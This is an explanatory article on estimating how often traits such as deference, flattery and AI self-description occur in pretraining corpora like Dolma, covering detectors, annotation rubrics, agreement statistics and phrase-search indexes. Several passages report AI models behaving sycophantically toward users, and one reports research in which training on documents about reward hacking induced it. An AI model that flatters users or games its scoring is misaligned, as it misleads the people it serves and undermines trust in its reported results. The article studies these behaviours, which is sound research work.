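# Measuring how often a behavioral disposition is expressed in a pretraining corpus

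## Why can some things in a training corpus be counted and others not?

A pretraining corpus is the text, trillions of words long, on which developers first train a language model to predict what comes next. Much of the model's later behaviour has roots in that text, so researchers want to know what it contains. Anyone with the files can count how often a name or a fixed phrase appears by searching for it. A disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, is harder to count. Deference, for example, is the habit of giving way when someone objects. People defer in too many wordings to list, and sometimes by saying nothing, so there is no single string to search for, and any figure for how common deference is has to be an estimate.

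### What a corpus contains

The Dolma corpus is a good example because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, published it. Ai2 built it for research on language models, including its own OLMo family. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists six sources, which were cleaned and cut from about 200 terabytes of raw text to 11. A document here is one web page, post, paper, book or code file. A token is the unit a model reads, either a word or a fragment of one. Dolma has roughly four tokens for every three words.

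| Source | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 3,734 | 2,479 | about 660 |
| GitHub (code) | 210 | 411 | about 1,960 |
| Reddit (social media) | 377 | 89 | about 240 |
| Semantic Scholar (papers) | 38.8 | 70 | about 1,800 |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 0.056 | 6.0 | about 107,000 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 6.2 | 4.3 | about 690 |
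| All | 4,367 | 3,059 | about 700 |

The last column matters because a trait's measured frequency depends on whether we count documents or tokens. Reddit supplies almost 9% of Dolma's documents but only 3% of its tokens, so a trait that appeared evenly across Reddit and nowhere else would look three times as common by document as by token. Counting by document also treats a Gutenberg novel the same whether a character grovels on one page or on all of them.

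A corpus also excludes text that its builders deleted. For the web pages in Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues kept only English text and removed repeated paragraphs, and these first steps cut 84% of the content. They then trained two classifiers, one for hateful text and one for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" text, and deleted every sentence that scored above a threshold. A count of insults in Dolma's web pages therefore partly reflects what those classifiers missed.

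To relate a count to a model's behaviour, a researcher has to use the version of the dataset that the model was trained on. Ai2's *Dolma* (2023), the dataset's page, lists six versions. Version 1.5 trained the small OLMo-1B, and a sample of it with about 1.9 trillion tokens trained OLMo-7B. Version 1.7, with new sources and stricter filters, trained OLMo-7B-v1.7. The paper describes version 1.6, for which Ai2 lists no model. Even a count from the right version can be misleading, because training may skip or repeat parts of the dataset. Version 1.7 holds 2.3 trillion tokens, but the training run used half of its Common Crawl portion and went through Wikipedia twice, for a total of 1.7 trillion.

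The same gap is wider in Dolma 3, the successor that Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models of late 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents, and a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens sampled from it. The pool has 137 billion tokens of code and the mix has 409 billion, so the model trained on the average line of code about three times. Web text shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion. The download page, Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, opens with a warning that the pool is not the data the models were trained on. A share measured in the pool describes what was available, which may differ a lot from the model's exposure, meaning how much of the trait it processed.

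Training also happens in stages that use different data. After pretraining, Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to teach it to handle long documents. Post-training followed, using example conversations, preferences between answers, and rewards. Ettinger and colleagues held back question-and-answer pairs and chat transcripts from pretraining and put them in the later stages. A search of the pretraining corpus may therefore miss most passages in which an assistant gives way to a user, because they may be in a mid-training set one-sixtieth the size.

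### A phrase, a fact and a disposition

A computer can count a stock phrase such as "you're absolutely right" by matching it exactly. Capital letters, curly apostrophes and line breaks complicate the matching, but a careful programmer can handle them and get a true count. Specialised search engines for corpora return such counts almost at once.

A rare fact is slightly harder to count. The chess master Akiba Rubinstein came from Stawiski, a small town in Poland. A document that contains both "Rubinstein" and "Stawiski" very probably states this or something close to it. A search for both names will miss a page that spells the town differently or only calls it a little place near Łomża, and it may catch a page about another Rubinstein. These errors are modest because the fact is hard to state without the names. Researchers have used this property to relate how often a fact appears to how well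 models learn it.

Deference can be expressed without any words about deference. In *Hamlet*, the prince points to a cloud and tells the old courtier Polonius that it looks like a camel. Polonius agrees. Hamlet then says it looks like a weasel, and Polonius agrees again. When Hamlet suggests a whale, Polonius answers, "Very like a whale." The line is clearly deferential, but only because Polonius has just agreed that the cloud looks like two other animals. The same four words in a book about sharks would not express deference, so a detector that reads one sentence at a time cannot tell the two uses apart.

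A disposition is even harder to count when it is expressed through silence. For example, a code reviewer asks why the author did not use a simpler method, and the author uses it in the next version without replying. Or an employee objects twice in an email thread and then stops. The evidence is in what changed or what is missing, and even a human reader may be unable to tell whether the person gave in or was persuaded.

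Phrases that suggest deference also appear in text where there is none. People write "you're absolutely right" sarcastically, to someone they already agreed with, or in articles complaining that chatbots overuse it, which mention deference without expressing it.

Better software would not resolve disagreements about how to define a trait. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that "toxicity", which they filter for, has no single definition. It varies with the task and with the social identities of the people who curate the data, and annotators' beliefs affect what they label as toxic. This problem exists even though toxicity has a ready-made set of labelled comments, on which they trained their classifiers. Someone counting deference must first decide what it is, and two sensible people may define it differently and get different counts from the same text.

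### Why anyone wants the number

Suppose a model flatters its users. Its developers would want to know whether it learned this from a few thousand very flattering documents or from faint examples scattered across billions, because the remedies differ. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how two researchers, Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, studied a similar question about an ability, social reasoning. They sampled 5.68 million documents from across Dolma 3's 576 categories and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document shaped a given answer. Literature, customer support, question-and-answer threads and writing about social life had an unusually strong influence on Olmo 3's answers to a social reasoning test. When the researchers made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its score fell more than when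 they did the same with random documents from that category.

That is good evidence that the kind of text matters, but influence differs from frequency. A category can matter a great deal despite being small, or matter only because there is so much of it, and we need to know how much there is to distinguish these cases. Similarly, for a disposition such as flattery, we can't say that one passage has an unusually strong effect on a model without some idea of how many such passages the model was trained on.

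Filtering is the more practical reason. If one Dolma document in 10,000 flatters its reader, the corpus contains about 437,000 such documents. A filter that wrongly removes 1% of harmless documents would also discard about 44 million of those. Losing 1% of the corpus may be acceptable, but less so if that 1% contains most of the polite correspondence. If flattery instead appears weakly in a fifth of all conversations, no filter can remove it without also removing much of the conversational data, and developers would do better to work on the later stages of training.

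The remaining, more theoretical reason is to test whether models learn common traits more readily than rare ones. This is plausible but could easily be false, since a model might learn some traits from a handful of examples and fail to learn others that appear constantly. Testing it requires measuring both how common each trait is and how readily the model learns it. A bad count can make the two seem related when they aren't, or hide a real relationship.

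### Detectors and their errors

Reading Dolma at one document a minute, without sleep, would take about 8,300 years. So researchers use a detector, which is any procedure that flags some texts and not others. Every detector makes two kinds of mistake. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 documents express deference.

| | Flagged | Passed over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses deference | 40 | 10 | 50 |
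| Does not express it | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of documents with the trait (5%). Sensitivity is the share of deferential documents that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of other documents that it flags (38 of 950, or 4%). Precision is the share of flagged documents that are deferential (40 of 78, or about 51%).

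The flagged share, 7.8%, is too high by more than half. The error grows as the trait gets rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 documents were deferential and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 4 of them along with about 40 others. Precision would fall to 9%, and the flagged share, 4.4%, would be almost nine times the true share.

A detector can also give the correct prevalence because its errors cancel out. If it missed 10 of the 50 deferential documents and wrongly flagged 10 others, its estimate would still be exactly 5%. That would be good enough for measuring prevalence, but using the detector as a filter would leave a fifth of the deferential documents in the corpus.

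Researchers have four kinds of instrument to choose from:

- Phrase search counts exact strings that tend to go with the trait.
- A topic or style proxy counts documents of a kind in which the trait ought to be common, such as customer-support threads for deference.
- A classifier labels each text for the trait itself, and may be a small model trained on labelled examples or a large one that follows written instructions.
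- Activation methods run the text through a language model and check whether the model's internal state shifts in a direction that separates text with the trait from text without it.

Cost strongly affects which method people use. The software that Soldaini and colleagues wrote for Dolma can score documents, paragraphs or sentences with either a pattern match or a simple classifier, and by their estimate one large rented machine could filter all 200 terabytes of raw text in five days. Running a large language model on the same text would cost vastly more, so people mostly apply the more careful methods to samples.

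### Closed corpora and open ones

All of these instruments need the training text, which the companies behind the leading commercial models do not release. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, does not help much. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers out of 100 for openness about their models and practices. Alibaba got 26 and DeepSeek 32, although both publish their weights. Training data was again a weak area for most of the 13 companies scored.

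New disclosure laws have changed this less than one might hope. California has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026, and the European Union also requires a summary. OpenAI's disclosure, which Orr (2026) gives as an example in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but a list like this contains nothing researchers can count.

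Researchers therefore make direct measurements on open corpora and the smaller models trained on them. Ai2's public release of Olmo 3 was complete enough for Google engineers to retrain the 7-billion-parameter model in September 2026. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* that the retrained model matched the original through both pretraining and mid-training. Two months later Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with their training data and, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, 1,707 snapshots saved during training. Researchers can use these to check how much of a trait the data contained and when in training the trait appears.

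It is much less clear whether a figure from Dolma is any guide to the data behind a commercial model. Even corpora drawn from the same web crawl with similar filters differ. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, trained a small model to identify which of three such corpora a passage came from. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When choosing between two of the corpora, it was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers with unlimited time were right 63% of the time. The differences also carry over into models, since text generated by models trained on three different corpora could be traced to the right corpus 89% of the time.

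This is a reason to distrust any single percentage offered as the rate for "the web", though it does not prove that deference is more common in one corpus than in another. Some of the difference is formatting. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and similar features, accuracy on the two-way choice dropped to 72%. Their work also suggests an indirect way to study closed data, because the random text a model generates reflects the proportions of the sources in its training mix, and a classifier can estimate those proportions from the output. So far this works for broad domains, which are far easier to tell apart than a deferential reply and a merely polite one.

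## What counts as one expression of flattery, deference or AI self-description?

Before counting flattery, researchers have to decide whether a flattering character in a novel counts, and whether to count documents or sentences. Some of these choices change the result by a factor of hundreds.

### Expression and mention

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox who wants a crow's cheese praises her beauty and asks to hear her sing. She opens her beak and drops the cheese. Many versions end with a warning about flatterers. The fox's speech expresses flattery, even though the fox is the villain and the author disapproves. The warning only mentions flattery, and an essay against flattery may contain only mentions. A measurement of what a model trains on should count the fox's speech, because the model has to predict those lines like any others. Someone building a filter might decide differently, since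 few people would want to remove the fable from the corpus.

AI self-description raises the same problem. "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" expresses the trait when an AI writes it in a chat. A teacher who quotes the line to complain that a student pasted it into an essay mentions the trait without expressing it. The student's essay is harder to classify, because an AI wrote the sentence but the student is supposed to be the author.

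Philosophers call this the use-mention distinction, and language models have had trouble with it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, gave models hateful or false statements along with replies that rebutted them, often repeating their words. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of rebuttals to hate speech and 23% of rebuttals to misinformation. Newer models may do much better, but part of the difficulty comes from the text itself, since people writing online often leave out quotation marks.

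Explaining in the prompt how discussing a behaviour differs from exhibiting it reduced the errors. The classifier prompt for HarmBench, a test of whether models produce harmful text, similarly excludes text that discusses a behaviour "without actually exhibiting" it. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) reprints the prompt.

Mentions can still affect a model, so it is better to count them separately than to discard them. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large model on documents that described invented events and repeatedly warned that the story was false. The model's average rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the work, the effect extended to documents intended as warnings. Training on an essay against flattery might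 therefore make a model more flattering.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) without demonstrating it. In this preliminary work, such documents could make the behaviour either more or less common. Fine-tuning concentrates these documents, so essays scattered through a pretraining corpus may have much less effect.

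### Who shows the trait, and in how much text

Customers and companies grovel to each other, so annotators should record who expresses the trait and towards whom. This can't be recovered later from a yes-or-no label, and which speakers matter depends on the research question. For studying how assistants come to flatter users, the most relevant text is probably replies by someone in a helping role, human or AI. Flattery by any speaker counts if the question is only whether a model's training data contained it.

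Automated judges sometimes attribute an expression to the wrong speaker. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sycophancy in advice, used GPT-4o to judge whether replies were vague. GPT-4o sometimes flagged replies that told users it was fine to feel unsure, although the uncertainty was the user's. It also counted general remarks about the importance of empathy as empathy towards the user, which confuses mentioning empathy with expressing it.

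The measured frequency also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose each turn in a conversation has an independent 5% chance of containing flattery. About 10% of two-turn conversations will then contain some flattery, compared with 64% of twenty-turn conversations, even though the rate per turn is the same. Counting by token instead makes flattery look rarer, since a 12-token compliment makes up only 2% of a 600-token reply, even if it sets the tone for the whole reply.

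The turn is usually the best unit for conversation because it has one speaker and responds to something. Novels and essays mostly lack turns, so passages of fixed length are a workable substitute. With either unit, annotators may need to read the surrounding text as well. In Hamlet, Polonius's "Very like a whale" is one short turn, but to label it correctly an annotator needs to know that he has just agreed that the same cloud looks like a camel and then a weasel.

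### Out of how many?

A hypothetical corpus contains 1,000,000 documents. In 2,000 of them, one person contradicts another exactly once, and in 600 of those, the person contradicted gives way.

- Prevalence is 600 out of 1,000,000, or 0.06%.
- The opportunity rate is 600 out of 2,000, or 30%.

Giving way is very rare when measured by prevalence, but common as a response to contradiction when measured by the opportunity rate. Adding another million documents of source code would halve the prevalence without changing the opportunity rate.

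The opportunity rate looks closer to what a language model learns. During pretraining, the model's penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, given the text before it. To simplify, suppose that only two things can follow a contradiction, giving way or holding firm. If the model gives probability *q* to giving way, its average penalty over the 2,000 exchanges is

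−0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*)

which is lowest at *q* = 0.3. The 998,000 documents without a contradiction don't enter into it.

The absolute number of examples matters because it limits how well the model can fit that rate. A person estimating the rate from 2,000 exchanges would have a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 2,000), or about one percentage point. With 20 exchanges, it would be about ten points. The comparison to a neural network is inexact, but a network also has less evidence when examples are few, and errors on so few exchanges add almost nothing to its total training loss. It therefore makes sense to report both the rate and the counts behind it.

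This argument is weaker than it looks, because "contradiction" is the researcher's category and the model can use much finer distinctions. Suppose 1,500 of the exchanges are forum arguments, in which 150 people give way (10%), and 500 are complaints to customer service, in which 450 staff do (90%). The overall rate is still 30%, but a well-trained model would predict 10% on the forum and 90% in customer service, rather than 30% in both. An opportunity rate is therefore informative only if the situations it covers are fairly similar.

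The other 998,000 documents may matter too. A model uses the same parameters for all its text, so something it learns from polite letters could carry over to arguments.

It can also be unclear what counts as an opportunity. Almost any reply is an opportunity for flattery. For AI self-description, the opportunities might be all turns by an AI or only those that follow a question about what the AI is, and the two choices would give very different rates. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar contrast from Anthropic's data on real use of its model Claude, in which the rate of sycophancy was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in the rest.

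### The several things called sycophancy

Researchers who study flattery and deference in AI often call both "sycophancy". Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and sorted the behaviours by whether they concerned the user's opinions or the user as a person, and by whether they were explicit or implicit. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with a factual or logical error, while only one covered implicit deference to the user's competence or status.

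They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but language that conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. A count of "sycophancy" that followed these experts' usage would include most flattery and miss a lot of deference.

The choice of definition can reverse a result. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, but ELEPHANT ranked a Gemini model as the least sycophantic.

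Even a narrow definition such as "gives way when contradicted" leaves open whether giving way to a correct objection should count. Sinha (2026) found in *SycoBench-600* that a model willing to change its answer did not necessarily do so selectively. In the invented corpus, perhaps 500 of the 600 people who gave way were wrong and sensibly admitted it, which most readers wouldn't call deference.

### What ELEPHANT measured in human text

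ELEPHANT is especially useful for corpus work because Cheng and colleagues scored human replies with the same rubric as the models' replies. They started from the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others, and measured four ways of protecting it:

- **Validation:** the reply offers emotional support, for example by calling the user's feelings valid.
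- **Indirectness:** the reply makes suggestions and avoids telling the user what to do.
- **Framing:** the reply accepts the assumptions behind the question.
- **Moral:** the reply takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

GPT-4o labeled each reply yes or no for validation, indirectness and framing. The human replies to open-ended advice questions came from earlier studies. Other human replies were the top-voted comments on posts in r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault.

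| Human replies to | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended advice questions | 22% | about 20% | 60% |
| Posters judged at fault | 7% | 8% | 47% |
| Posters judged not at fault | 25% | 10% | 83% |

The table has no moral column because Cheng and colleagues did not measure a human rate for it. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,591 conflicts from the other party's point of view and counted how often a model told both parties that they were not in the wrong. The average was 48%. The researchers assumed that a person would endorse only one side, which is plausible for someone who has read both accounts but less obvious for someone who has heard only one.

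These human figures are opportunity rates, counted per request for advice. They are direct evidence about one kind of text in pretraining corpora, but they don't measure the behavior's share of any corpus. They also vary a lot with the situation. Top-voted comments may not be typical either, especially on a forum where users expect a blunt verdict.

The rubric counts a behavior whether or not it is excessive. "I'm sorry to hear this" counts as validation even when sympathy is appropriate. A reply counts as accepting the framing unless it challenges the question, so the 60% includes people who just answered the question. Cheng and colleagues account for excess by subtracting the human rate from the model's rate. Human text scores zero on that measure by construction, so only the raw rates are useful for a corpus.

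The models' raw rates also raise some doubt about the argument about conditional rates. A model that reproduced these human replies would validate about 22% of people asking for advice, but the 11 models averaged 72%. This doesn't refute the argument, which concerns pretraining, because the models had also gone through post-training. In three post-training datasets, the preferred replies to personal questions were slightly more validating than the rejected ones (38% against 33%). The human replies may also differ from the advice in the models' own training data. Even if the argument holds, a corpus rate alone is not enough to predict how a finished assistant will behave.

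The dimensions are too weakly correlated to combine into one useful score. In human replies to the open-ended questions, the strongest correlation between any two was 0.27, between validation and indirectness. In replies to posters at fault, no correlation exceeded 0.09. The list of dimensions has also changed. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, listed five behaviours. The later version left out "indirect action", which meant advising someone to cope or reflect when they could change their situation. It had appeared in 17% of human replies.

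Some distinctions may be hard to find in text at all. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted one small model, Gemma-2-9B-it, to respond to 948 situations with three modes of sycophancy. A judge model then tried to identify the condition behind each reply from five options, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. It was right 57.8% of the time overall, but this varied by mode:

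- 72.0% for agreement that sought approval
- 48.6% for agreement out of warmth
- 18.7% for agreement that avoided conflict

The modes were easy to separate in the model's internal activations, but the difference often wasn't visible in its text. A corpus rubric should therefore cover only what a reader can see, such as whether a speaker withdrew a claim, and not the speaker's reasons.

### Writing a rubric and checking agreement

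A coding rubric puts all these decisions in writing so that different people can apply them in the same way. One for deference might read as follows:

> A turn counts as deference if the speaker had stated a view, someone objected, and the speaker then dropped or softened the view without a new reason. This includes turns by fictional characters but excludes descriptions of other people's deference. The annotator should read the five preceding turns and mark the turn "unclear" if they cannot tell whether the speaker was persuaded.

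The definition also needs a minimum strength and examples of borderline cases, since people rarely disagree about clear ones. HarmBench's rubric, for instance, excludes vague or very short instances. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no labels don't record intensity.

Two annotators then label the same sample independently. In this invented example, they label 1,000 replies.

| | B: deferential | B: not deferential | Total |
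|---|---|---|---|
| A: deferential | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A: not deferential | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 920 replies, or 92%, which sounds excellent. But two people who each flagged a random 10% would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), mostly by both saying no. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

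κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both annotators here would report a frequency of 10%, even though each rejected 40 of the 100 replies that the other flagged.

In ELEPHANT, three expert annotators labelled 150 examples for each of validation, indirectness and framing. After a pilot round in which they discussed their disagreements, their agreement was 0.70 to 0.74 on Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two people. GPT-4o's agreement with their majority vote was 0.65 to 0.70 on Cohen's kappa.

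Judge models can agree closely on labels that are often wrong. Jain and colleagues had a second judge model repeat the task of identifying modes. Each judge was right only about 58% of the time, yet the two agreed with a kappa of 0.67, evidently because they made many of the same mistakes.

Low agreement may come from a vague rubric or missing context, which are both fixable, or from people having different ideas of the trait. When Ye and colleagues' experts rated behaviours without a shared rubric, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.184, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average over all 106 experts had a reliability of 0.960, mostly because the group was so large. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). That gives 0.96 for 106 experts but only 0.40 for three, which is a more realistic number of raters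 for a labelling project.

ELEPHANT's annotators agreed with each other much more than the experts did, which is some evidence that people disagree more about the word "sycophancy" than about narrower behaviours. The comparison is rough because the experts rated short descriptions on a seven-point scale, while the annotators labelled actual replies yes or no.

If careful annotators with the same rubric and enough context still disagree, the trait has a different frequency in that corpus for each reasonable reading of the definition, rather than a single true one. For example, if a strict annotator flags 4% of replies and a lenient one flags 10%, researchers should report both figures along with the rubric. Labelling more replies would make each figure more precise but wouldn't narrow the gap between them.

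## What can searching for phrases tell us?

Once researchers have a rubric, the easiest way to look for a trait in trillions of words is to search for phrases that tend to go with it, such as "as an AI language model" for an AI's description of itself. Counting a phrase exactly takes seconds. Using that count to estimate how often the trait appears requires people to read and label samples, and it works much better for AI self-description than for deference.

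### How to search trillions of tokens

Scanning a whole corpus for every query would be too slow, so search tools build an index in advance. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia et al., 2024) uses Elasticsearch, a general-purpose search engine with an inverted index, which lists the places where each word occurs, like the index of a book. To find "as an AI", the engine takes the documents that appear in the lists for all three words and keeps those where the words are adjacent and in the right order.

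An index only helps someone who already knows what to search for, so Elazar and colleagues also wrote counting tools that read an entire corpus once, splitting the text among many processors and adding up the results. These tools can find, for example, the most common ten-word sequences. There are too many sequences to hold in memory, so the tool assigns each one to a slot in a table of fixed size. Two sequences occasionally share a slot, which makes the counts slightly inaccurate.

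Pretraining corpora contain a lot of boilerplate. "You can follow any responses to this entry through" appears about 784,000 times in C4, a corpus of web pages. About half the documents in another corpus, RedPajama, are duplicates. A phrase count includes every copy. That makes sense for measuring what a model trains on, but a page copied a thousand times is evidence about only one writer.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) instead uses a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end. The table below lists the suffixes of "banana" in alphabetical order, with a marker for the end of the word.

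| Row | Suffix | Starts at letter | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (end marker) | 7 | a |
| 2 | a | 6 | n |
| 3 | ana | 4 | n |
| 4 | anana | 2 | b |
| 5 | banana | 1 | (none) |
| 6 | na | 5 | a |
| 7 | nana | 3 | a |

The column of starting positions is the suffix array. Every occurrence of "ana" starts a suffix, and alphabetical order puts those suffixes next to each other, in rows 3 and 4. To count "ana", the program only has to find the first and last rows of that block, which it can do by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. Even for the 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma 1.7, finding each end takes about 42 halvings.

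Infini-gram sorts tokens rather than letters. It uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for an entry in the suffix array, so an index of Dolma 1.7 takes about 18 terabytes. On RedPajama, counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was.

Storage is the main obstacle to indexing larger corpora this way. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the storage needed by using an FM-index, a structure that biologists often use to search DNA. The index stores the last column of the table in compressed form and only one in every 32 entries of the suffix array. The program can reconstruct the text from that column, so it doesn't need a separate copy.

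A program searches an FM-index backwards. To count "ana", it starts with the final "a", which begins rows 2 to 4. The letters before those rows are "n", "n" and "b", so "na" occurs twice. The first and second "n" in the last column correspond to the first and second rows that begin with "n", which are rows 6 and 7. The letter before each of these rows is "a", so "ana" also occurs twice.

The resulting index is 44% of the size of the text. Xu and colleagues put the figure at about 200% for Elasticsearch and 600% for infini-gram's suffix array. The smaller index is slower to search. Counting a phrase of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, but counting a passage of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds.

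OLMoTrace, which also runs on infini-gram, starts from something a model has written. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. The program finds these by multiplying together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and choosing the lowest results.
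3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and response.

OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to search for matches to a typical response. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. OLMoTrace also doesn't show how often a phrase occurs, since it displays at most ten documents per stretch of text. It is more useful for finding phrases to count, because a researcher can run it on a model's description of itself and see which wordings also occur in the training data.

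### Which corpora are searchable now

In June 2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation listed Dolma 1.7, C4, RedPajama and the Pile, a 2020 corpus that combines 22 sources. It also listed DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 4.3 trillion tokens, and the pretraining mix of Ai2's OLMo 2 models. Users could search all the training data for three finished Ai2 models, including the post-training data.

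Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, was not on the list. OLMoTrace does work with Olmo 3, according to Ai2's November 2025 announcement, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. It runs in the Ai2 Playground, a website for trying out models, and Ai2 (2026) was still adding tools to the site in August. Anyone who wants phrase counts from Dolma 3 may need to build an index with the software that Liu, Min and colleagues released.

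Infini-gram mini covers more text. Its *API Endpoint* page lists 83 terabytes, made up of DCLM-baseline, the Pile and the seven Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. The snapshots have not gone through the filters that developers apply before training, so counts from them reflect the web better than they reflect any model's training data. Comparing the snapshots could still show whether a chatbot phrase became more common from month to month as more web pages came from AI.

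The ten corpora that Elazar and colleagues studied date from 2023 or earlier, so their index is now mostly of historical interest. Older counts can also become hard to repeat. For example, infini-gram's *Changelog* (2024) announced the withdrawal of the Dolma 1.6 index when version 1.7 became available. Researchers who publish a count should therefore name the exact index they searched.

### Counting an AI's descriptions of itself

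Šekrst (2026, *Who Put the I in AI?*) used phrase counts to study where language models get their statements about themselves. She searched two pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma 1.7, and two post-training sets for OLMo 2. The post-training sets are an instruction mix of example conversations (about 0.65 billion tokens) and a preference mix of paired better and worse answers (about 0.53 billion tokens). She combined the counts for capitalised and lower-case forms, and for straight and curly apostrophes. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

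| Phrase | Pile | Dolma 1.7 | Instruction mix | Preference mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I am a language model | 0.00 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |
| I don't have personal opinions | 0.00 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have access | 72.2 | 99.8 | 729 | 1,489 |
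| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

"As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, and it is about 9,400 times as dense in the instruction mix as in Dolma. The sizes of the post-training sets are estimates, but a 10% error would matter little with a gap this large. The common phrase "I don't have time" serves as a control. It is more common in both pretraining corpora than in either post-training set, so the gap isn't simply due to post-training data containing more first-person sentences.

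Šekrst's counts for the preference mix include both chosen and rejected answers, so they show that the phrase is common in the mix but not that annotators preferred answers containing it.

Raw counts differ much less between the two datasets than rates do, because Dolma is about 4,000 times the size of the instruction mix. "As an AI language model" occurs 742 times in Dolma and 1,737 times in the instruction mix. "I am an AI" occurs more often in Dolma, 1,795 times to 331.

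Šekrst also counted the phrases "the chatbot said", "the chatbot replied", "asked the chatbot" and "the AI responded", which report what a machine said. Together they occur 1,415 times in Dolma and 138 times in the Pile, but only once in the two post-training sets combined. She concludes that pretraining text describes machines speaking, while post-training text is written in a machine's voice.

The claim about post-training is well supported, because developers chose to build the instruction mix from conversations with an assistant. The counts are weaker evidence for the claim about pretraining. If the reported-speech phrases were as common in post-training text as in Dolma, we would expect about 0.6 occurrences in 1.2 billion tokens, so finding one is not evidence of a difference, as Šekrst acknowledges.

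Dolma also contains the first four phrases in the table about 2,850 times, twice as often as the reported-speech phrases. Some of these are surely lines from stories or quotations in articles about chatbots. Others may come from chat transcripts that people pasted into web pages, in which case a machine really did write the phrase. The study does not report labels for these hits, so the proportions are unknown. Šekrst did hand-check 452 flagged passages and found 19 false positives, but all 452 came from a model's output rather than from Dolma.

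The models' behaviour is better evidence for her view. Šekrst tested the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at 32 points in pretraining. Of the 765 continuations in which the model described itself as an AI, 74% came from prompts that set up a story about a chatbot. This figure is somewhat inflated, because those prompts make such a description likely. But when the prompt was a plain question such as "Are you conscious?", the model described itself as an AI in only 0.8% of continuations. Across all the prompts, it did so in 1.8% of continuations at the end of the main pretraining stage and 31.1% after instruction tuning.

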